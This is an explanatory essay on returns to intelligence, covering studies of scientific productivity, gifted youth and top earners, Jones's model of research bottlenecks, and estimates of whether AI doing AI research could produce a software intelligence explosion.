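Researchers' intelligence has never jumped suddenly, but researchers alive at the same time differ in ability, and psychologists and economists have followed some of the most able for decades. If returns to intelligence stay high within the human range, the most able people should achieve far more than the merely able. They do in science, but the evidence on the rich and powerful is weaker and easier to misread.

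### A few scientists write much of the literature

Scientific output has a heavy tail, meaning that a small minority of authors write far more than the average. In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed a simple rule for it, now called Lotka's law:

authors with n papers = authors with one paper / n^2

If 100 authors in a field write one paper each, about 25 others write two, 11 write three and one writes ten. The 155 authors with ten or fewer papers write 294 papers in total.

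| Papers per author | Authors | Share of all authors | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 65% | 34% |
| 2 | 25 | 16% | 17% |
| 3 or 4 | 17 | 11% | 19% |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 8% | 30% |

The exponent varies between fields, but the pattern is common. This pattern does not prove that the most productive authors are much more able, because luck can produce a heavy tail even among equally able people. Suppose 1,024 equally able researchers each toss a coin once a year for ten years, and each head doubles the researcher's output because a lucky result brings grants and good students. The luckiest 17% would then typically produce 56% of the work. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage.

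Small differences can also multiply. If a good paper requires eight steps, from choosing a question to answering reviewers, a researcher who is 25% better at every step produces about six times as much (1.25^8). This researcher achieves disproportionately more, but the advantage could come from patience, health or fundraising skill instead of intelligence.

### Luck and lasting differences among physicists

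Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was as likely to be the first as the last or any other in the sequence. The researchers therefore modelled impact as

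citations = Q × p

Here Q is a number that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is a luck factor that changes with every paper.

On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p was 0.93 and the variance of Q was 0.21. Luck therefore accounts for about 82% of the variation in impact between single papers. But luck averages out over a career, so across 50 papers per physicist, Q accounts for about 92% of the variation in average impact. A physicist two standard deviations above the mean in Q gets about 2.5 times as many citations per paper as a typical physicist.

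In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra says that Q captures how other scientists perceive a person's output and may reflect the person's institution, location or gender. It is therefore not a measure of intelligence. The sample leaves out everyone who quit early, so lasting differences among all who start a career in physics could be wider. The model shows that some physicists have a persistent advantage, but working out how much of it comes from intelligence requires scores from intelligence tests taken before their careers began.

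### Does extra ability still help at the very top?

Since the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has given 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for students four or five years older, and then followed them into adulthood. Because the exam is too hard for most children that age, it can separate the very able from the exceptionally able, whereas both groups would get top marks on an ordinary school test.

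Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, report that 30% of participants who scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part of the SAT, roughly the top 1 in 200, later earned a doctorate. The share was 50% among those who scored at least 700, roughly the top 1 in 10,000, and about 1% in the US population. The gain from 30% to 50% is smaller than the gain from 1% to 30%, but the share earning doctorates cannot exceed 100%, so this measure has to flatten eventually.

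Differences among highly able people are easier to see in achievements that few of them reach. In *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), about 15% of 320 participants from the top 1 in 10,000 in ability held a patent, compared with 1% of the population. The review also covers more than 2,300 people in the top 1%, divided into quarters by their childhood scores. Over 25 years later, the top quarter was more likely than the bottom quarter to have published research, obtained a patent or reached a high income.

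Better credentials do not fully explain this advantage. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1% and compared only those with the same level of degree. Within each level, people who had scored higher in mathematics as children were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Family background could still explain part of the difference, since nobody can assign intelligence at random. The project also offered talented children faster courses, which may have helped the most able more than the others.

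The Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, provides a second test. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. They compared scores with later careers, adjusting for country and year. Scores run from 0 to 42, with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 11. Each extra point was associated with

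- a rise of one percentage point in the chance of a doctorate in mathematics
- 2.6% more mathematical publications
- 4.3% more citations

If the percentages compound, scoring one standard deviation higher corresponds to about 33% more publications and 59% more citations. Achievement rose steadily with the score, with no sign of a plateau. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

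Several things could bias these estimates. A six-problem contest is a noisy test of ability, and if luck on the day caused 30% of the variation in scores, the true effect of ability would be about 40% larger than the measured one. Scores also reflect training and enthusiasm for mathematics, which makes the effect of intelligence look larger than it is. Only 22% of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, so part of the gain may come from high scorers being more likely to choose the career rather than doing better in it.

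The differences are widest for top prizes. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) reports that one in 56 gold medallists at the Mathematical Olympiad went on to win a major scientific prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 Caltech undergraduates. But prizes go to the highest-ranked candidates, so a small lead in ability can produce a large lead in prizes. *Invisible Geniuses* also reports that gold medallists are 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from top-ten departments to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. However, only about nine people in the sample won it, and candidates must be 40 or younger, which favours those who start early.

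Success also depends on opportunity. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than those from rich countries with the same score, about the same gap as that associated with a 13-point difference in score. The advantage of Olympiad medallists may be limited to mathematics and nearby fields. Agarwal and colleagues found that chemistry Olympiad participants had won only one major prize and biology Olympiad participants none, though the biology contest began only in 1990.

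These findings count against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed studies of that idea and found little consistent support for it. It also reports a correlation of only about 0.16 between test scores and creative achievement in the general population. A weak correlation can still mean large differences at the extremes. If the correlation is 0.2 and ability and achievement both follow bell curves, someone three standard deviations above average in ability is more than four times as likely as an average person to be in the top 1% for achievement.

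### What happens to a field when a star scientist dies?

An exceptional scientist may achieve a great deal and still be replaceable, because someone else might have made the same discoveries slightly later. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

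| Papers in the field after the star's death | Change relative to similar fields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the 1% most cited papers | +38% |
| All authors | +5.2% (could be chance) |

Deaths are close to a natural experiment because their timing usually has little to do with the state of a field. About 41% of these scientists died suddenly, and the main results also held for sudden deaths alone.

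The fall in co-authors' output suggests stars made the people around them more productive. But newcomers from other fields more than made up for it, and they drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A star can therefore gain a lot from being ahead while adding less to the field than their own record suggests.

The counts exclude the star's own papers, so they do not measure everything the field lost. The study also selected stars by funding, citations, patents and honours rather than intelligence. It is therefore better evidence about the effects of eminence than of intelligence, since eminence brings influence over rivals however a person became eminent.

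### Do the highest earners have the highest scores?

The best evidence for flattening comes from Sweden, which once tested the cognitive ability of nearly every young man for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

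The researchers concluded that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Random errors in the test cannot explain the plateau, because they cancel out when researchers average the scores of many men. If the test was too easy for the most able men, it could hide some differences between them, but the plateau is too low for that to explain it fully.

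However, Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each income level, while returns to intelligence concern the average income of people at each ability level. Average income can keep rising with ability even if average ability levels off as income rises. Suppose a town has 1,000 able people, one standard deviation above average in ability, and 100 exceptional people, three standard deviations above.

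| | Able people | Exceptional people | Average ability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 100 (10%) | 30 (30%) | +1.46 |
| Very high income | 10 (1%) | 3 (3%) | +1.46 |

Exceptional people are three times as likely as able people to reach either of the two income groups, but average ability is the same in both groups. The Swedish plateau is therefore compatible with the finding that the top quarter of precocious children were more likely than the bottom quarter to reach the top 5% of incomes.

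The plateau does show that, among men who already earn €60,000, a higher score does not predict higher pay. Selection can explain some of this. Men with lower scores who earn that much probably had other advantages, such as drive or good connections, that help them rise further. Some of the ablest men may also choose research over better-paid work. In line with this, average ability flattened less sharply when the researchers ranked jobs by prestige instead of pay.

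The University of Amsterdam (2023) adds that the study covers only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden. Pay may follow a different pattern in countries where top earners are paid more.

### Are the most powerful people the most intelligent?

Barak and Edelman doubt that superhuman strategy would give an AI much power. They argue that if intelligence were the main source of power, the most intelligent people would lead states and firms, and they point out that this is not the case.

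This observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because exceptionally intelligent people are rare. In a country of ten million, 1,000 people are in the top 1 in 10,000 for intelligence. Suppose each of them is 50 times as likely as anyone else to become one of the country's 100 most powerful people. The group would still supply an average of only 0.5 of the 100, so nearly all of the most powerful people would come from the rest of the population.

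The Olympiad studies avoid this problem by starting with able people and counting how many succeed. A comparable study of power would follow people tested in childhood and count how many became ministers or chief executives. It would also have to account for ambition, since many gifted people never seek office. *Intellectual Precocity* lists a deputy assistant to a US president and a vice president of a Fortune 500 company among its 320 exceptional participants, but without a comparison group these are anecdotes.

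Other evidence suggests that intelligence has little effect on who ranks highest among people near the top. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their cognitive ability. But this compares whole occupations, so it cannot show whether a cleverer politician gains more influence than other politicians.

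There are also good reasons to expect exceptional ability to bring smaller returns in politics than in mathematics. A mathematician can fail at ten problems and still become famous for solving another, and a correct proof stands even if colleagues dislike its author. A politician needs continuing support from other people, faces rivals who try to undo every success, and may lose office after one mistake.

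### Beyond the human range

Human minds differ little in design. The best mathematician alive has a brain of roughly ordinary size, made of the same kinds of cells as everyone else's, and can't copy it. Studies of careers therefore cover only a narrow range of possible minds, and diminishing and compounding returns to intelligence can look almost identical over such a range.

Suppose, for illustration, that human ability runs from 0.9 to 1.1 on some true scale, x. The table compares three formulas for achievement.

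| Formula | x = 0.9 | x = 1 | x = 1.1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x^2 / (1 + x^2), which never exceeds 2 | 0.895 | 1 | 1.095 | 1.98 |
| x | 0.900 | 1 | 1.100 | 10 |
| (1 + x^2) / 2 | 0.905 | 1 | 1.105 | 50.5 |

Within the human range, the highest and lowest predictions differ by only about 1%, far too little for any study of careers to detect. At ten times average ability, the highest prediction is about 25 times the lowest. Real studies also lack an absolute scale of ability like x, since test scores only compare people with one another.

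Neither side can therefore safely extrapolate from human data. The steady gains among Olympiad participants make it unlikely that returns in mathematics flatten below the level of the best humans, but they could flatten just above it. A plateau in Swedish pay might not apply to a system that can think much faster than people or run many copies of itself.

Sinatra and colleagues count as luck everything that makes one of a physicist's papers more successful than another. If a more capable mind could predict which projects would succeed, some of that luck would become skill. Otherwise, even a more capable mind would have to try many projects and see which ones worked.

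## How much can smarter researchers speed up science?

Trying many projects takes equipment, materials and time as well as thought, so even a brilliant researcher may have to wait for results. In his 2025 paper on AI in research, Benjamin Jones models how much research speeds up when machines get better at only part of the work. Researchers could use his model to measure what Amodei called the "marginal returns to intelligence".

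### Research as a set of tasks

In the model, a research project consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much slow tasks hold back the whole project. The last of these is the strength of the bottlenecks, which Jones represents by the exponent θ:

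rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic average, which depends mostly on the lowest values. The harmonic average of 1 and 1 is 1. Raising the second number to 1,000 raises the average only to 1.998, and it can never exceed 2.

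Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the example of a rocket that needs 1,000 parts but is missing its engine. It will not fly, however good the other 999 parts are. He adds that AI benchmarks usually report an ordinary average of correct answers, which can make a model look more useful for research than it is. A score of 98% is excellent in an exam, but the 2% of answers that are wrong could ruin a research project.

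### How much would unlimited intelligence add?

Jones defines machine intelligence as how productive machines are at the tasks they do. He proves that when a laboratory divides a fixed budget among its tasks to make progress as fast as possible, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence equals the machines' share of research spending.

In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes to labour, so Jones often uses one-third as the machines' share. A 1% improvement in machines would then speed up progress by about 0.33%. As machines improve, each further 1% adds less, because laboratories spend a smaller share of their budgets on them and the gain shrinks with that share.

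With harmonic averaging, Jones's results reduce to a simple formula:

progress relative to today = 1 / (m + h)^2

Today m is 1/3 and h is 2/3, the shares of spending on machine tasks and human tasks. Making machines four times as productive halves m, and unlimited productivity reduces it to zero. If machines with unlimited productivity also take over a fraction of the human tasks, h falls by that fraction. The table gives Jones's four main cases.

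| Tasks at which machines become unlimited | m | h | Progress relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1.44 |
| All the tasks machines already do | 0 | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All of those and 25% of human tasks | 0 | 1/2 | 4 |
| All of those and 90% of human tasks | 0 | 1/15 | 225 |

Progress in the model is proportional to the research budget, at least at first. Unlimited intelligence at the tasks machines already do would therefore speed up progress no more than multiplying the budget by 2.25, so a rival with 2.25 times as much to spend could keep up without better machines.

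The next table uses the same model to show what happens when machines improve by a limited amount, under Jones's assumption that they initially do half of all research tasks.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
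| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

In Jones's model, returns to intelligence diminish quickly if people keep most of their research tasks. If machines take over every task, progress rises in proportion to their productivity, so returns do not diminish. The model is therefore compatible with both the high-returns and the low-returns view, depending on how much of the work AI can do. Jones calculates that progress cannot speed up tenfold until machines take over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent the machines are.

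The figure of 225 is probably too high for any science that needs physical equipment, because it assumes that telescopes and centrifuges also improve without limit. If half of the spending on machines goes to equipment that AI cannot improve, m stays at 1/6. The maximum then falls from 225 to about 18 with 90% of human tasks automated, and from 4 to 2.25 with 25% automated.

Even a small acceleration would matter if it lasted. Jones points out that if yearly productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, which is 1.44 times as fast, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years, instead of about 15 times. But multiples like his 1.44 describe only the initial speed-up, which would fade if ideas get harder to find.

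### How strong are the bottlenecks?

These results depend heavily on θ. If machines account for one-third of spending, unlimited improvement at their current tasks raises progress at most 2.25-fold if θ is −1, 3.4-fold if it is −0.5, and about 86-fold if it is −0.1, with no ceiling if it is 0.

Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them, and about −1 in the typical field.

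These estimates are based on differences among people rather than machines, a weakness Jones acknowledges in a footnote, though he argues that the same principles apply. No research team has ever had a member a thousand times as productive as the others, so applying the estimates to very capable AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. Replacing one person with another also leaves the tasks much the same, whereas a far better researcher might find a way to skip some of them.

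Jones also points to machines that already far outperform people. A computer takes about a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not seem to be advancing vastly faster than before. This example avoids extrapolating from people, but the claim about economists is only an impression, since nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. Statistical software also cannot decide which question to ask, so we can learn little from its history about a machine with better judgment.

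### A ceiling on the whole economy

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to everything an economy produces. They divide production into physical inputs, P, and intelligence, I, and combine them like this:

output = (τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ plays the same role as Jones's θ, and τ is the weight on physical inputs. If ρ is below zero and physical inputs stay fixed, output approaches a ceiling no matter how much intelligence grows. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* compares this to a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because arms can move only so fast.

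The height of the ceiling depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu set ρ at −0.67, which they borrow from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace labour with capital. They set τ at 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in wages. If both inputs start at one unit, these values put the ceiling at about 11 times the starting output. Their alternative values for τ, 0.35 and 0.1, would put it at about 5 and 32 times. Elevenfold economic growth from AI would be little evidence that intelligence brings small returns. If ρ is above zero, there is no ceiling.

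Physical inputs may not stay fixed either. A reader of Kording's essay objects that software may be the main limit on robots, in which case better AI would also supply more physical labour. Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve much more slowly than AI. They report that the price of an industrial robot fell by about 80% in 30 years, while the price of AI text has recently halved about every six months. But past robot prices are a poor guide to how useful robots would be with much better software.

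### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and smaller gains in fields such as drug development, which depend on experiments. The events of 2026 are a rough test of this prediction.

In mathematics, AI settled famous open problems within months of one another. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow and was one of the Millennium problems, a short list of the most prestigious questions in the field.

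On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs confirmed the proof within about a day. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

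AI can also do mathematics in bulk. In October, OpenAI released results from a single internal model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems, and put the cost of each very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model therefore made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten. Those problems didn't require laboratory experiments, so a more capable model might solve many of them.

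People still did some of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months and that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians expect to need years to extract its main ideas. Computers can establish in a day that the hypothesis is true, but anyone who wants to use the methods elsewhere must wait for people to understand them.

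Medicine moved much more slowly. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company calls the trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before a company asks for approval. Even smarter researchers would have to wait to see whether the drug slows the scarring, because they cannot speed up the disease.

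Jones's model predicts this contrast, but there are other possible explanations. Computers can check a proof automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics than on biology. A theorem also counts as soon as someone proves it, while a drug counts only when patients can use it, so medicine would look faster if it were measured by promising molecules instead of approved drugs. Rentosertib also had to pass earlier trials before reaching Phase 3, so its design reflects the AI of several years ago. A better test would compare fields whose results are equally easy to check but which differ in how much they depend on slow experiments.

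### Why does economy-wide productivity show so little?

Economy-wide figures so far fit the low-returns view. Jones estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while overall productivity has roughly tripled. Kording and Marinescu cite research showing that information technology never added more than one percentage point to yearly growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

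Studies of recent AI show a similar pattern. In particular jobs, generative AI raised productivity by 15% to 56%. But Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4%, which comes to 1.4% across all workers because most people did not use AI. These surveys came before the AI agents that now complete day-long tasks, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

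These effects may be so small because bottlenecks also exist between industries. Combine harvesters and computers have made food and calculation very cheap, but a restaurant still needs cooks and waiters much as it did 50 years ago. People now spend more on meals out than on computers, so further improvements in computers affect only a small part of what they buy. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow industries then hold back the economy.

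Another explanation is delay. Soft Machines' *Productivity and artificial intelligence* gives the example of electricity, which raised productivity only after owners reorganised factories built for an older source of power. Kording and Marinescu cite a report which found that only 5% of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools. They suggest this may be a sign of saturation, but it could equally mean that most firms have barely started.

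The delay and bottleneck explanations both predict small effects at first, so current figures cannot distinguish between them. Productivity growth should rise once firms have reorganised if delay is the main cause, but stay low if bottlenecks are. Neither outcome would directly measure strategic returns, because national productivity is an average over everyone, including rivals who use the same AI. A firm or state with exclusive access to a better system could gain a lot without changing the average much.

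### Can a smarter researcher get round a bottleneck?

People who hold the high-returns view can object that Jones's cases keep the slow tasks as slow as before, when a smarter researcher might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Suppose a company runs 20 drug trials a decade and one candidate in ten works, so it gets two new drugs. If a better researcher chose the candidates and half of them worked, 20 trials of the same length would produce ten drugs.

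This reply is strong, but the gain has limits. The company can never get more than 20 drugs from 20 trials, and the first one arrives no sooner than before. To get further, the researcher would have to replace the trials, for example with a quick blood test that reliably predicts whether a drug will work. But proving the test is reliable would require slow trials too.

Jones accepts part of the argument. He describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew, helping them decide where to look. In his 2026 talk, he said AI could help overcome bottlenecks, but he expected the biggest effects in work already done on computers. He thinks laboratory experiments will still hold back progress in biology.

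Jones proposes measuring θ directly by listing all the tasks in a project, varying how well people or machines perform each one, and recording how the final result changes. An easier test is to track the machines' share of research spending, which his formulas predict should fall if the bottlenecks are strong and AI improves only at tasks that machines already do. Starting from one-third, the share would drop to about 14% if machines became ten times as productive, and to about 5% if a hundred times. A rising share would suggest that AI is taking over human tasks or that the bottlenecks are weaker than Jones thinks.

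Neither measurement fully tests whether intelligence can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. A full test would require researchers of different ability, human or AI, to pursue the same goal with the same number of experiments, such as making an enzyme work faster using 100 laboratory tests. A test of this kind already exists for AI research, where experiments run on computers. If progress per experiment in biology kept rising with each better model, slow experiments would limit science much less than Jones's cases suggest. If it levelled off, faster progress would require more laboratories or quicker experiments.

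## Can AI research by AI produce compounding gains?

AI research differs from biology because its experiments run on computers and its product can do research, so a better AI system can help build the next one. Yudkowsky's three scenarios differ in how strong this feedback is, and economists have since tried to measure it. They usually ask whether progress would keep speeding up if AI systems did the research and the developer bought no more chips. Many writers call this a software intelligence explosion.

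### The condition for speeding up

The answer depends on a number called r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a developer gets from given hardware, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. If r is constant,

software efficiency = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

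To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But once efficiency has doubled, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who work through any given amount of research in half the time. The time that each doubling takes, relative to the last, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

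Progress accelerates if r is above one, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows if r is below one, because each doubling takes longer. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

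With an r of 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about nine years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for such a limit. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

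Progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. If researchers do not duplicate one another's work, r is the inverse of β, Bloom and colleagues' measure of rising difficulty. Their β of 0.2 for computer chips corresponds to an r of 5, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. People, not chips, did the research, so chip progress did not accelerate explosively. Their estimate for the US economy corresponds to an r of only about 0.3.

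### Estimates of r

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of cumulative effort, both measured in doublings a year. Software efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings, and cumulative effort grows at the same rate as staff if staff growth is steady. The resulting r is 1.07.

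Other researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had their best data for the chess engine Stockfish. They also studied programs that recognise images, learn by trial and error, solve logic problems, or find the best solution under constraints (linear programming). Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models. Tadepalli compares these studies with the work of Eth and Davidson (2025), who compared progress and research growth across several fields. The table's ranges come from different statistical methods, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

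| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning by trial and error | – | 0.46–3.67 |
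| Erdil and colleagues | Logic problems | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown. The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper, like Eth and Davidson's, draws heavily on earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, likewise takes its value of 1.25 from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

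Dividing growth rates also assumes that research effort caused all the progress. If progress attracts researchers, or if something else drives both effort and progress, the estimate may be wrong. Erdil and colleagues warn that this method probably overestimates returns in chess substantially, and say they could not correct for such effects even in their best data.

The most serious difficulty is that none of the recent progress in language models happened on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If computing power made up half of research input and grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, total input would grow by about 1.48 doublings a year instead of 1.24, which would lower Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.90.

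More chips may also have made the discoveries more valuable. Tadepalli cites an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and a factor of only 2.6 came from changes whose benefit doesn't. A developer with fixed hardware might therefore find much less to improve than the historical record suggests. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected more chips, and that with fixed hardware they would look for different ideas.

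### Can AI do enough of the research?

The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research and that enough copies of a system can replace any researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, gains therefore compound only if AI becomes cheaper to run fast enough and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if it only takes over more tasks, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more work.

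Tadepalli estimated the shrinking human share from the lengths of METR's tasks and the growth of its time horizons. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. The second condition has its own version of r, which Tadepalli estimated at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and falling running costs were the tighter limit in 80%.

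Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result for automation may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are easier to specify and check than much real research. On the other hand, the model includes little benefit from AI becoming better than the best people at choosing what to study.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Testing an idea for a better AI system often requires training one, and a million AI researchers would make little progress if they had to wait for the same few chips. Better researchers could use the chips more efficiently by choosing experiments more carefully, or by using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

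*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per researcher, computing power and researchers can probably replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs for a one percent change in their relative price. The inputs can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above one, but a shortage of either limits total output if it is below one.

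When Whitfill and Wu counted computing power directly, their estimate was 2.58, far above one. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models, which need more computing power each year, the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thought is useless without more large experiments. In that case, software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware only if it would also accelerate with a fixed human staff and no help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

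The data cannot show which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its final models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not change the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in it over the years could distort both.

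A more direct test is to give researchers of different ability the same equipment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight new AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

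Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Final scores relative to the experts' results, by contrast, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If both trends continued, each doubling of the score would come with almost five doublings of efficiency. Chip time saved is the better measure of how quickly a developer could repeat familiar kinds of improvement, but final scores better indicate how far those improvements go.

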